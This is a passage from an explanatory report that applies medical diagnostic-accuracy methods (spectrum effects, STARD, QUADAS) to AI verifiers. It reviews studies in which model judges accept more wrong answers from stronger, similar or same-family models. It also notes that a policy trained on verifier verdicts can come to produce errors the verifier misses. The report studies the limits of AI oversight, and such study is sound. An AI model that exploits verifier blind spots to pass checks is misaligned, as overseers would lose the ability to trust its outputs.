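Severity is the best understood part of that mix. Many diseases have no natural boundary. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when blood sugar passes a threshold, and random measurement error mostly misclassifies people close to the threshold. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this by moving a population's average while keeping the threshold fixed. As prevalence fell from about 50% to 2%, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, with changes of around 30 percentage points.

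When a disease is defined by a threshold on a normally distributed trait, a larger share of cases are borderline if the disease is rare. If the threshold is at the population's average, half the people are sick, and 38% of both the sick and the healthy are within half a standard deviation of it. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, only 2.3% of people are sick, and 73% of them are that close to it, compared with 4.5% of the healthy. Similarly, if a policy's work improved across the board, its remaining errors would mostly be near-misses. Experiments with weaker and stronger models suggest a similar pattern for verifiers.

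Severity can also differ between groups with nearly the same prevalence. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (2009), Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues studied *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in 106 Portuguese shipyard workers and 102 Mozambican hospital patients, all with indigestion. A genetic test, their reference standard, found the bacterium in 98% of the Portuguese and 93% of the Mozambicans. The same experienced pathologists then looked for it in stomach tissue from both groups under a microscope. They found 100 of the 104 Portuguese infections (96%) but only 63 of the 95 Mozambican ones (66%).

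The likely reason is that the Mozambican infections were sparser. Among infections that both methods detected, 21% of the Mozambican ones were mild, compared with 5% of the Portuguese. This explanation is based only on infections the pathologists saw, because nobody could grade the density of the 32 they missed. The laboratories also prepared the samples for the genetic test differently. Lunet and colleagues argue that if this made the test miss some Mozambican infections, the microscope's true sensitivity there would be even lower.

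A test's specificity depends on which other conditions the people without the disease have. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure, also rises in kidney failure and in high blood pressure in the lungs. The marker will therefore give more false positives in a hospital with many such patients than among healthy volunteers. For a verifier, the equivalent is a correct output that looks wrong, such as a valid proof by an unusual method. A balanced set whose correct outputs are all conventional would understate the FRR.

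Earlier tests also affect the mix of patients. The women in the French referral clinic had been referred because of an abnormal smear. Women with the kinds of disease that smears tend to miss were less likely to reach the clinic, which would raise the sensitivity measured there. Many of the healthy women had already had one false alarm and were prone to another, which would lower the specificity. A filter in front of a verifier selects in the opposite direction, because the errors that reach the verifier are the ones the filter missed.

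Selection can also make a test look worse. Rutjes and colleagues found that studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test had half the diagnostic odds ratio of studies that chose patients by symptoms. They speculate that doctors treat the obvious cases without the test and never refer the unlikely ones, which leaves mainly the hard cases to be tested.

A test's accuracy may also depend on what the person reading it knows about the patient. In the French study, pathologists first read the smears under normal working conditions. Two other pathologists later reread them without any clinical history and settled disagreements by consensus or with an independent expert. On the second reading, the gap in sensitivity between clinic and screening shrank from 23 percentage points to 14, and the gap in specificity from 34 to 15. Elie and Coste attribute part of the original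 difference to knowledge of the patient's history, although the second reading was also more careful. Such knowledge can't explain the dipstick result, because the laboratory staff didn't know what the doctors suspected.

### Bias or effect?

Researchers disagree about what to call this variation. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that Ransohoff and Feinstein never used the phrase "spectrum bias", and they prefer "spectrum effect" because tests naturally perform differently in different groups. Kohn and colleagues use "bias" to mean a flaw in a study whose patients differ from those doctors see in practice. The two usages are compatible. The dipstick's sensitivity varies between patients, which is an effect, but a study that measured it only in typical cases and reported 92% for everyone would be biased. Similarly, when a verifier accepts 18% of a weak policy's errors and 57% of a strong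 policy's, the difference is an effect, but it would be biased to report 18% as the rate for the strong policy.

Elie and Coste, following earlier work, distinguish the two terms differently. They call a difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups a spectrum effect, and call it a spectrum bias only if the likelihood ratios differ too. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds of disease, so it determines what a doctor should conclude from that result. For a negative result it is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which equals FAR / (1 − FRR), the verifier's factor in Bayes' rule. A negative smear multiplied the odds of disease by 0.12 in the referral clinic and by 0.32 in screening, so it was much weaker evidence of health in screening, and Elie and Coste class this as a bias. The woman's age changed sensitivity or specificity in the ordinary readings,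 but had no detectable influence on the likelihood ratios once they had adjusted for other factors.

This distinction is less firm than it looks. A test with two possible results has two likelihood ratios, LR+ for a positive result and LR− for a negative one, and together they determine its specificity:

specificity = (LR+ − 1) / (LR+ − LR−)

If a test is informative, its two likelihood ratios together determine both its sensitivity and its specificity. If either rate truly differs between two groups, at least one likelihood ratio must differ too. An effect without a bias, in Elie and Coste's sense, must therefore be a difference that is too small to matter in the ratios or that the study had too few patients to detect in them.

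### Where accuracy hardly changed

The usual pattern has exceptions. *Accuracy of Xpert Clostridium difficile assay*, a meta-analysis of a genetic test for a bowel infection, reports a sensitivity of 99% in studies with a prevalence below 15% and 97% in studies above it. Specificity was 96% and 95%, respectively. The difference in sensitivity is opposite to the usual one, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it may be due to chance. Usher-Smith and colleagues' simulations suggest why some tests vary so little. When they gave the sick and the healthy well-separated distributions, few people were near the threshold, and sensitivity at a prevalence of 20% was 98% instead of 85%. The accuracy of a test that is almost always right varies little unless the test is used on patients who are hard to classify.

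Other reviews removed two-group studies and saw little change. In *Clinical accuracy of instrument-based SARS-CoV-2 antigen diagnostic tests*, sensitivity was 76.6% and specificity 98.5% without them, close to the figures for all studies together. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* also found little change after removing four studies, but the confidence interval for sensitivity in the remaining five runs from 59% to 92%, which could hide a considerable change. Both reviews also compared the remaining studies with a total that included them, which is less likely to reveal a difference than comparing the two designs directly. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* compares separate groups of studies of a blood marker for sepsis. The area under the curve, a summary of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.90 in six trials whose controls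 included healthy people and 0.85 in four whose controls were all ill with similar symptoms. The reviewers called the two results similar and didn't test the difference for significance.

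## What STARD and QUADAS ask of an accuracy study

A published sensitivity is hard to use without knowing which patients it came from. Medical researchers developed STARD and QUADAS to address this. STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) is a checklist of what authors should report when they study a test. QUADAS (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies) helps people who review many such studies together decide how far to trust each one. Both first appeared in 2003. STARD was revised in 2015 and extended to AI-based tests in September 2025, and new versions of QUADAS came out in 2011 and February 2026. Both are meant for medical tests, but most of their guidance also applies to verifiers.

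### What authors should report

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al., 2015) lists 30 items that every report of an accuracy study should include. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar et al., 2016) explains the reason for each item and gives examples from published work.

Authors should first state the test's intended use and its place among other tests (item 3). A triage test, which decides who gets a more expensive examination, needs very high sensitivity if doctors will use it to rule out a disease. A test used to confirm a disease needs very high specificity. In a paper about a verifier, the authors would state here whether the verdicts will be used to filter outputs, reward a policy or estimate its accuracy.

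Items 6 to 9 cover how participants were selected. Authors report the eligibility criteria, how they identified participants (by symptoms, earlier test results or a registry, for example), the place and dates, and whether they enrolled every eligible person, a random sample or a convenience sample. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a study of children with sore throats that enrolled patients only when its first author was in the emergency department. A study with different criteria for sick and healthy participants is called "multiple-gate", another name for the two-group design. Excluding patients can also distort results. For example, studies of the exercise electrocardiogram can overstate its accuracy by leaving out patients on beta blockers, heart drugs that interfere with the test. A verifier study would do the same if it dropped solutions too long for the verifier to handle well.

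Items 21a and 21b describe case mix most directly. Under 21a, authors report how severe the disease was in patients who had it, and under 21b, which other conditions the rest had. Cohen and colleagues show why severity matters with exercise tests for coronary artery disease, which detected 39% of patients with one diseased vessel, 58% of those with two and 77% of those with three. If 70% of a clinic's patients with the disease have one diseased vessel, 20% have two and 10% have three, the test will detect 47% of them. If the one-vessel and three-vessel proportions are swapped, it will detect 69%. This calculation requires both the distribution of severity and the sensitivity at each level. Item 21a covers only the distribution. Sensitivity at each level falls under item 17, on analyses of how accuracy varies, which authors can report only if they did them.

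Under STARD, a study should also report what the reference standard was, why it was chosen, and, in a flow diagram, who received it. Cohen and colleagues write that in up to 26% of diagnostic studies some participants never get the reference standard, most often because it is invasive. In verifier studies, the high cost of expert grading can have the same effect. Suppose a verifier rejects 80 of 100 wrong outputs and accepts 20. If experts grade every rejected output but only one in ten accepted outputs, they will find the 80 rejected errors and about two of the accepted ones. The FAR will then appear to be 2 out of 82, or 2.4%, instead of 20%, unless the analysis corrects for the unequal grading.

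Finally, authors should print the full two-by-two table (item 23). In one study, doctors asked patients with suspected appendicitis whether driving over speed bumps hurt. It did for 33 of the 34 who had appendicitis and for 21 of the 30 who didn't. Readers can calculate a sensitivity of 97%, a specificity of 30% and a prevalence of 53% from these counts. The balanced accuracy alone, 64%, would not show that the question misses almost no cases but gives a false positive for most patients without appendicitis.

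STARD-AI, the extension for AI, adds 18 new or modified items. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, chose them after consulting more than 240 people. They encourage authors to describe their datasets, the AI test and how they evaluated it, and to consider algorithmic bias and fairness. STARD-AI is for AI systems that diagnose patients, but the same questions about data apply to a language model that judges another model's outputs.

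### Whether reporting improved

More than 200 medical journals have endorsed STARD, but reporting has improved only modestly. According to Bossuyt and colleagues, studies published after 2003 reported an average of 1.4 more STARD items than earlier studies (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2).

Largely the same team made two later comparisons of reporting over time, each in a different journal. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use...*, scored studies in *Radiology*, which made STARD compulsory in 2016. The median score rose from 18.0 of 29 items in 2015 to 19.5 in 2019. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting...*, found that the mean score in *European Radiology*, which only encouraged the use of STARD, rose from 15.1 to 16.3. The items that describe case mix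 and the reference standard changed unevenly.

| Share of studies reporting | *Radiology* 2015 | *Radiology* 2019 | *European Radiology* 2015 | *European Radiology* 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive, random or convenience sample | 56% | 93% | 45% | 54% |
| Severity of disease | 90% | 85% | 93% | 86% |
| Alternative diagnoses | 59% | 74% | 76% | 67% |
| Reference standard in detail | 62% | 63% | 45% | 44% |
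| Flow diagram | 38% | 96% | 21% | 50% |
| Two-by-two table | 5% | 11% | 10% | 19% |

Each column covers only 27 to 72 studies, so changes of ten points may be due to chance. The increase in flow diagrams at *Radiology* is too large for chance to explain, but only three of the journal's 27 studies in 2019 printed the two-by-two table.

Neither comparison can separate the effect of STARD from a general improvement over the same years. In *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies*, the share of items reported rose after STARD appeared, from 65% to 74% for MRI and from 62% to 79% for CT, but stayed at about 72% for SPECT, a nuclear scan. Good reporting was associated more with a journal's impact factor than with mention of STARD in its instructions to authors. Authors may also pay the checklist little attention. Only five of the 74 studies of bedside ultrasound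 covered in *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* cited STARD in their methods.

All these figures measure reporting, and a well-reported study can still have a poor design. The EQUATOR Network notes in *21a. Participants with and without the target condition* that reporting guidelines don't prescribe how to design or conduct research. Researchers who compare severe cases with healthy controls can get full marks if they report that they did so. At *Radiology*, two-group studies and studies of ordinary patients had the same median score, 18.5, though there were only nine two-group studies.

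### How reviewers judge a study

QUADAS is for judging a study's design. The first version had no overall score, only 14 questions that reviewers answered with yes, no or unclear. In *Evaluation of QUADAS* (Whiting, Weswood and colleagues, 2006), three reviewers independently rated 30 studies. Between 85% and 91% of each reviewer's answers matched the final consensus, but agreement on individual questions ranged from 50% to 100%.

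QUADAS-2 grouped the questions into four domains: patient selection, index test (the test under study), reference standard, and flow and timing. Reviewers judge the risk of bias in each domain using "signaling questions", such as whether the researchers enrolled a consecutive or random sample and whether they avoided a case–control design. For the first three domains, reviewers also judge whether the study applies to the review question.

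*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) changed the standard against which reviewers judge studies. Reviewers now begin by writing down each question their review should answer and describing the ideal test accuracy trial for it. They then compare actual studies with that trial. According to the University of Bristol, which hosts the tool's website, the ideal trial helps reviewers assess applicability and keeps their judgments about bias focused.

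Reviewers also now judge each accuracy estimate that matters for their question, rather than the study as a whole. A single paper may report sensitivity at a threshold the researchers fixed in advance and at another they picked after seeing the results. The second estimate is more likely to be too optimistic, and a single judgment of the whole paper would hide that difference.

An Analysis domain has replaced Flow and Timing, which covered whether the interval between the two tests was appropriate, whether every patient received the same reference standard, and whether all patients were in the analysis. The reference standard domain is now called Target Condition. Reviewers can answer signaling questions with "probably yes" or "probably no", and "no information" has replaced "unclear".

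It's too early to know whether QUADAS-3 leads to better judgments. *Piloting QUADAS-3* (Tomlinson, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-stage pilot that included a workshop with 16 participants and interviews with seven researchers who thought aloud as they used the tool. Participants liked the ideal trial and the judgment of separate estimates, but their opinions are weak evidence that two reviewers will agree or be right.

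### Biased estimates and estimates for the wrong population

An estimate is biased if it differs systematically from what a flawless study of the same population would have found. Cohen and colleagues give the example of people who apply the reference standard when they already know the test result. Knowing it may sway them to agree with the test too often, which makes the test look too accurate. The same could happen if human graders saw a verifier's verdict before they graded a solution. The resulting FAR would be wrong even for the solutions in the test set.

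An estimate can also be sound but describe the wrong population. Even if the urine dipstick's 92% sensitivity in patients with many typical symptoms is sound, it would mislead a doctor whose patients have few. *Detecting delirium in patients with acute stroke*, a review that used QUADAS-2, notes that a study may not apply to the review's question if its patients differ from those in the question, or if its researchers used or interpreted the test differently or defined the condition differently.

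Whether a study is biased or just not applicable depends partly on the review question. The early CEA study could give a fair estimate of sensitivity in advanced colorectal cancer, but its 97% sensitivity comes from the wrong population for someone who wants to screen healthy people. Reviewers are less likely to confuse the two problems if they first write down their question and the ideal trial to answer it.

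### An appraisal of a verifier test set

In an invented example, researchers report a balanced accuracy of 93% for a verifier, a language model that judges solutions to mathematics problems. They took solutions from a model two generations older than the current one, compared each final answer with an answer key, and kept 500 correct and 500 incorrect solutions. The verifier rejected 30 of the correct solutions and accepted 40 of the incorrect ones, so its FRR is 6% and its FAR is 8%. A team wants to use this verifier to filter the current model's solutions. The appraisal below uses the four domains of QUADAS-3, with signaling questions mostly from QUADAS-2.

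The team wants to know what share of the current model's incorrect solutions the verifier would accept, and what share of the correct ones it would reject. In an ideal trial, researchers would draw a random sample of the current model's solutions to its users' problems. They would run the verifier exactly as the team plans to use it, with the prompt and threshold fixed in advance. Experts who didn't know the verifier's verdicts would grade every solution, and the analysis would include them all.

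In the Participants domain, solutions take the place of patients. The correct and incorrect solutions here come from the same model, which is better than comparing planted errors with another model's best work. But the researchers sampled the two groups separately, so the design is still case–control. The harm depends on how they picked the 500 incorrect solutions from all those the old model produced, which they don't explain. A random draw would leave the FAR unbiased for that model. Requiring one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem would exclude every problem the model never solves, and perhaps its most persuasive errors too. The risk of bias is unknown, but the set clearly fails on applicability because the team wants to check a different model.

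The verifier is the index test. If it sees only the problem and the solution, it meets the blinding criterion, because it can't see the grade. If its prompt includes the answer key, the team can learn little from the results about its accuracy on users' problems, which come without one. The researchers don't mention whether they tuned the prompt or threshold on these same 1,000 solutions. Cohen and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold afterwards to maximize accuracy is likely to make the estimates too optimistic, especially in small studies. It's also unclear whether the verifier was trained on solutions from the old model, which could make that model's errors unusually easy to recognize.

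In the Target Condition domain, the condition to detect is that a solution is incorrect. The study does well on two of the questions because the researchers compared every solution with the same key, before any verdict could influence them. But the key contains only final answers, so it doesn't test the reasoning, which is a serious concern if users will rely on the argument as well as the number. The researchers also give no error rate for the key. Where the key is wrong, a correct solution can end up among the 500 labeled incorrect, and if the verifier rightly accepts it, the measured FAR rises.

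The study does well at first on the Analysis domain because its two-by-two table accounts for all 1,000 solutions, but some solutions may have been dropped earlier. Suppose the researchers began with 550 incorrect solutions and discarded 50 for which the verifier returned no verdict. The FAR would be 7.3% if the team's filter treats a missing verdict as a rejection, and 16.4% if it lets those solutions through. Indeterminate results can be common in medicine, where Cohen and colleagues cite tests with rates of up to 40%. The 95% confidence interval for the FAR, about 6% to 11%, assumes 500 independent solutions. If the set contains ten incorrect solutions to each of 50 problems, the real uncertainty is probably larger.

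Judging each estimate separately gives different results for the same test set.

| Estimate | Value | Risk of bias, for the old model's solutions | Concern about applying it to the current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR | 8% | Insufficient information | High; probably too low |
| FRR | 6% | Insufficient information | High; direction unclear |
| Wrong share among accepted | 7.8% | High, because the researchers set the error rate at 50% | High |

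The overall ratings follow a rule from *Meta-Analytic Modeling to Define Decision Thresholds for Cerebrospinal Fluid Heparin-Binding Protein*, a review that used QUADAS-3. Under this rule, an estimate is high risk if any domain is high risk, and insufficient if no domain is high risk but at least one lacks information.

The researchers could settle whether the FAR and FRR estimates are at risk of bias by answering a few questions about how they built the test set. Their answers would not make the estimates applicable to the current model, because the set contains none of that model's solutions.

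### A policy can adapt to the test

In some respects verifiers are easier to study than medical tests. A saved solution doesn't change between the verifier's verdict and the grading, so STARD's item on the time between the two hardly matters. Researchers can also generate new solutions from the current model far more easily than a hospital can recruit patients, although experts still have to grade the solutions.

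The analogy with diagnostic tests fails when a policy learns from the verifier's verdicts. Cohen and colleagues want authors to report recruitment dates because test procedures, referrals and the severity of disease change over time. But patients don't acquire a disease because a test would miss it, whereas training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, so an error can become more common because the verifier misses it.

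An accuracy estimate could satisfy every domain of QUADAS-3 when training starts and no longer apply when it ends because the policy has changed, even if the problems, the verifier and the answer key stay the same. According to the University of Bristol, medical reviewers define the ideal trial once per review. For a verifier that provides rewards, the ideal trial would have to specify a stage of training, and researchers would have to repeat it as the policy changed. The medical analogy holds better if the verdicts only filter outputs and never feed back into training, although each new model still makes its own mix of errors.

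## Experiments that pair the same verifiers with weaker and stronger models

Zhou and colleagues gave the same verifiers solutions from weaker and stronger language models. Medical researchers use a similar design when they give the same test to different groups of patients to see how its accuracy depends on who is tested.

### The same problems, fifteen sets of errors

The experiment used 15 models, each as both policy and verifier. Fourteen were open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 12 benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions on college-level knowledge and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. Every problem had a known answer, which the verifier didn't see. The verifier read the problem and one solution, wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict.

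The verifiers judged eight of each model's 64 solutions to a problem, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions where possible. Weak models fail on many easy problems, while strong models fail mostly on hard ones, so their errors could differ because of the problems rather than the models. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured how often verifiers rejected wrong solutions using only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. They randomly chose one wrong solution per model for each problem, repeated this eight times and averaged the results.

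On mathematics, the FAR of the verifier Qwen2.5-72B, the share of wrong solutions it accepted, rose from 32% on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B to 83% on those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Verifiers already accepted most correct solutions from weak models and accepted slightly more from strong ones, so their FRR fell slightly. Medical researchers also tend to find a higher FAR and a lower FRR where a disease is rare, but rarity can't be the cause here because every model contributed one wrong solution per problem.

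The pattern held in all three subject areas and for nearly all verifiers. It also held for a larger verifier, Qwen3-235B, and for two other prompts, one of which told the verifier to solve the problem before judging. Two verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict showed it too, but their decline looks milder.

The incorrect half of each model's balanced set came from that model's own errors, so balancing didn't hide the effect. Suppose instead that a balanced set of Llama-3.1-8B's solutions were used to predict how well the verifier would filter a policy whose errors are like Qwen3-32B's. If that policy errs 5% of the time and the FRR is 5%, a FAR of 32% predicts that 1.7% of accepted solutions will be wrong. With the policy's true FAR of 83%, the figure is 4.4%, only slightly below the 5% error rate without filtering.

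The source of the errors matters for citations too. Kim and colleagues found that two verifiers missed 27% to 28% of the false citations that GPT-5.1 had written, but only 6% to 13% of those made by altering real citations. GPT-5.1 also did worst on the false citations it had written itself. Even a balanced set of altered citations could therefore make these verifiers look much better at catching false citations written by a model than they are.

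### Careless errors and coherent ones

Zhou and colleagues attribute the rise in FAR to a shift from surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, to consistent reasoning from an early mistake. In their example, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then counted the odd sums as even and gave a probability of 100%. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer, 13/18. GPT-4o left out the case in which both people pick 2, the only even prime, but made no other mistakes and reached 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution, although it had found the right answer when checking Llama's.

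In a larger test of the explanation, GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong solutions for surface-level errors: self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. The stronger the model that wrote the solutions, the smaller the share of its wrong solutions that contained such errors.

This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the test compares different models, and a stronger model's solutions also differ in other ways, such as style and length. A more direct test would take wrong solutions from a single model and compare how often verifiers reject those with and without surface-level errors. GPT-4.1-mini may also have missed contradictions in polished solutions for the same reasons the verifiers did, which would exaggerate the trend.

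### Where filtering helps most

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter solutions to 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty. Before filtering, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B, and filtering narrowed the gap to 2.5 points. Across all the models, filtering helped those of weak to medium strength most. GPT-4o rejected too many correct solutions from the weakest models and accepted too many wrong ones from the strongest.

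Filtering helps strong models less partly because the gain can't exceed the policy's error rate. The small gains alone therefore don't show that strong models make subtler errors. The evidence for subtler errors is that the verifiers reject a smaller share of strong models' wrong solutions.

Using a stronger verifier did little to restore the gain. GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a filter shrank as the policy became stronger. On the natural-language reasoning problems, both verifiers rejected fewer than half of the strongest model's wrong solutions, and the weaker Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did.

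Balanced accuracy was still a useful guide when it was measured on solutions from the same model whose solutions were being filtered. Zhou and colleagues measured it on half of the problems for three sizes of Gemma2, then filtered each model's solutions to the other half. The model with the best balanced accuracy was consistently the economical choice. It was the smallest model on easy problems, the middle one on medium problems and the largest on hard ones.

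### Shared family

Qwen3-32B is stronger than Llama-3.1-8B, but it also comes from the same developer as the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B. Some of the rise from 32% to 83% between the two models could therefore be due to the verifier being more likely to accept outputs from a related model.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, commonsense and factual knowledge. They compared how models judge their own solutions, those of other models in their family and those of models from other families. Verifiers that were better at solving the problems had a higher FAR on their own and their family's solutions, but a slightly lower one on other families' solutions. So filtering helped least when a model checked its own solutions and most when the verifier came from another family.

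Similarity between the policy and the verifier matters even when they come from different families. Lu and colleagues converted models' solutions into numerical vectors and found that verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from policies whose vectors were closer to their own. Policy strength could explain this result if strong models' solutions resemble one another and also contain subtler errors. But Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with a second measure, the probability that the verifier assigns to the policy's text. They expressed this probability relative to the average for each policy, so it mainly compares different verifiers judging the same policy, and differences in policy strength can't easily explain the pattern.

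A shared model family probably inflated the 83%, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Zhou and colleagues found the decline in nearly all verifiers, including those from other families. GPT-4o, whose developer made none of the other 14 models, also rejected a much smaller share of the stronger models' wrong solutions.

Lu and colleagues' results suggest that strong models' errors may also be hard to catch because the models have already checked their own work. The Qwen3 models they tested used phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" in 96% of solutions, and the DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A keyword count is a crude measure of checking. But if these models do correct some of their mistakes as they work, the errors left in their solutions are ones they have already missed once, so a second check by the same model or a similar one will find less.

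### Wrong keys and the choice of problems

Wrong answer keys inflate the measured FAR, so they could also explain part of the gap. Restricting the set to problems that every model got wrong increases this effect, because it keeps almost every problem with a wrong key. But wrong keys would have to be extremely common to explain the whole gap. If Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Qwen3-32B's real errors, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B, and accepted every solution that a wrong key had mislabeled, three quarters of the problems would need wrong keys to bring its overall rejection rate down to 17%.

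Restricting the comparison to shared problems prevents differences in difficulty from explaining the gap, but it also means that 83% isn't the verifier's FAR on all of Qwen3-32B's errors. Every problem counts equally, whether the model got it wrong once in 64 attempts or every time. In use, most errors would come from the problems the model gets wrong most often. The FAR in use would therefore be higher than 83% if the verifier accepts those errors more often than others, and lower if it accepts them less often.

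### Subtler errors, or higher scores for everything?

A verifier might accept more of a strong model's wrong answers because it gives all of that model's answers higher scores, including the correct ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports evidence for this from 19 reward models, which score answers instead of just accepting or rejecting them. With a fixed threshold, more of the stronger model's wrong answers passed. With a separate threshold for each policy, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often with only nine of the 19 reward models, about what chance would produce.

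The same thing could explain much of Zhou and colleagues' result. Suppose that Qwen2.5-72B accepted 90% of the weak model's correct solutions and 99% of the strong one's, which are invented figures that fit the reported trend. Suppose also that its confidence in correct and in wrong solutions follows two bell curves of equal width. If confidence rose by the same amount for all of the strong model's solutions, the FAR would climb from 32% to about 72%. Only the last 11 points, up to 83%, would come from the verifier getting worse at telling wrong solutions from correct ones.

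If higher scores are the problem, an engineer can respond by raising the threshold for the new policy. Setting it so that 90% of correct answers pass requires only correct outputs, and a good policy produces many of them. But test suites and verifiers that give a verdict without a score have no threshold to raise. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also reports that stronger models' wrong answers pass fixed tests more often. In either case, the FAR measured on the old policy is wrong for the new one until someone adjusts the verifier or measures the FAR again.

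### Do capable models make the same mistakes?

A verifier may also accept an error because it would have made the same one. Zhou and colleagues observed that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. For a verifier that did only this, the FAR would be a product of two shares:

FAR = share of the policy's wrong answers where the verifier is also wrong × share of those where both give the same wrong answer

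If these shares are 60% and 50%, the FAR is 30%. If a stronger policy fails mainly on questions that the verifier also gets wrong, and the two tend to give the same wrong answers, the shares might be 80% and 75%, which makes the FAR 60%.

Two studies found that capable models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying architecture. One possible reason is that accurate models rule out the implausible options and choose the same plausible wrong one. This would still be a problem for verification, because a verifier that also judges that answer plausible will probably accept it.

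*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a different measure of similarity, which removes the agreement that the models' accuracy alone would produce. Similarity again rose strongly with capability. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend. Both studies compare models answering questions, but a model may notice a mistake in someone else's solution that it would have made itself. The results make a shared blind spot likely, but neither study measures the FAR.

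*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with newer models. Eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The verifier saw only the question, the options and the chosen answer, so a persuasive argument couldn't mislead it. GPT-5.5 was right 80.5% of the time, so accepting all its answers would have been 80.5% accurate. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on those answers were 84% accurate, only 3.5 percentage points better.

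Choi and colleagues also calculate how many human labels a verifier could save in estimating a model's accuracy. When Claude Sonnet 5 judges GPT-5.5, calibrating the verifier would take about four times as many labels as grading GPT-5.5's answers directly. Under their formula, this is possible only if Claude Sonnet 5 accepted more than half of GPT-5.5's wrong answers, even though it answered more of the benchmark's questions correctly than GPT-5.5 did. The verifier that saved the most labels was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. But the two pairs differ in both verifier and policy, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the policy's strength.

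Adding verifiers helps less if they miss the same errors. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

### Replications with newer models, and with people

Even the strongest models in Zhou and colleagues' main experiment are far behind current ones. Zhu and colleagues partially replicate the experiment with seven policies, some of them newer. Their raters were small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None of these companies developed any of the policies, so raters and policies sharing a model family can't explain the results.

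Each rater first judged an answer without the policy's explanation and could reason before deciding. It later judged the same answer with the explanation, replying only yes or no. Zhu and colleagues group the wrong answers by whether the rater had first accepted or rejected them, and report the rejection rate in the second judgment for each group. The overall rejection rate must lie between these two rates, which gives a range for the FAR.

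| Policy | Accuracy, grade-school problems (GSM8K) | FAR | Accuracy, competition problems (MATH500) | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75% | 28–53% | 33% | 9–29% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 78% | 24–41% | 47% | 20–38% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 88% | 23–49% | 49% | 13–39% |
| Grok-4 | 93% | 50–93% | 79% | 27–49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 74–93% | 99% | 71–99% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97% | 57–78% | 90% | 19–22% |
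| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 65–84% | 98% | 83–100% |

On the grade-school problems, the raters accepted at least half of the wrong answers from each of the four most accurate policies. On the competition problems, they accepted at most 29% of OLMo2-7B's wrong answers and at least 83% of Qwen3-8B's.

Llama4-Maverick is an exception on the competition problems, where it was 90% accurate but the raters caught about four in five of its errors. One possible reason is that unfinished responses count as wrong and are easy to reject. This could also explain why Grok-4 was only 79% accurate there, well below the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Accuracy can therefore be a poor measure of how subtle a model's errors are.

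The figures for the most accurate policies also rest on very few wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues sampled 200 questions per benchmark, so a policy that is 98% accurate gets about four wrong, and one or two faulty answer keys could change its FAR considerably. They controlled for model family but, unlike Zhou and colleagues, didn't restrict the comparison to problems that every policy got wrong. Zhou and colleagues didn't control for model family in their most striking pair. Both studies still found that verifiers usually miss more of the errors of stronger models.

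It is less clear whether people do too. Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 competition problems, half of them correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. With about 150 judgments in each condition, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The explanations didn't noticeably help the students find errors. The results combine all the responses, so they don't show whether stronger models' errors were harder to catch.

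### Different models, or one model that improves?

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B differ in training data, style and developer as well as strength, and a single policy might change less than this as it improves. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after they were trained to reason. After this training, the models solved more problems but also accepted a larger share of their own wrong solutions. The training changed the verifier as well as the policy, so the policy's errors may not have caused the increase.

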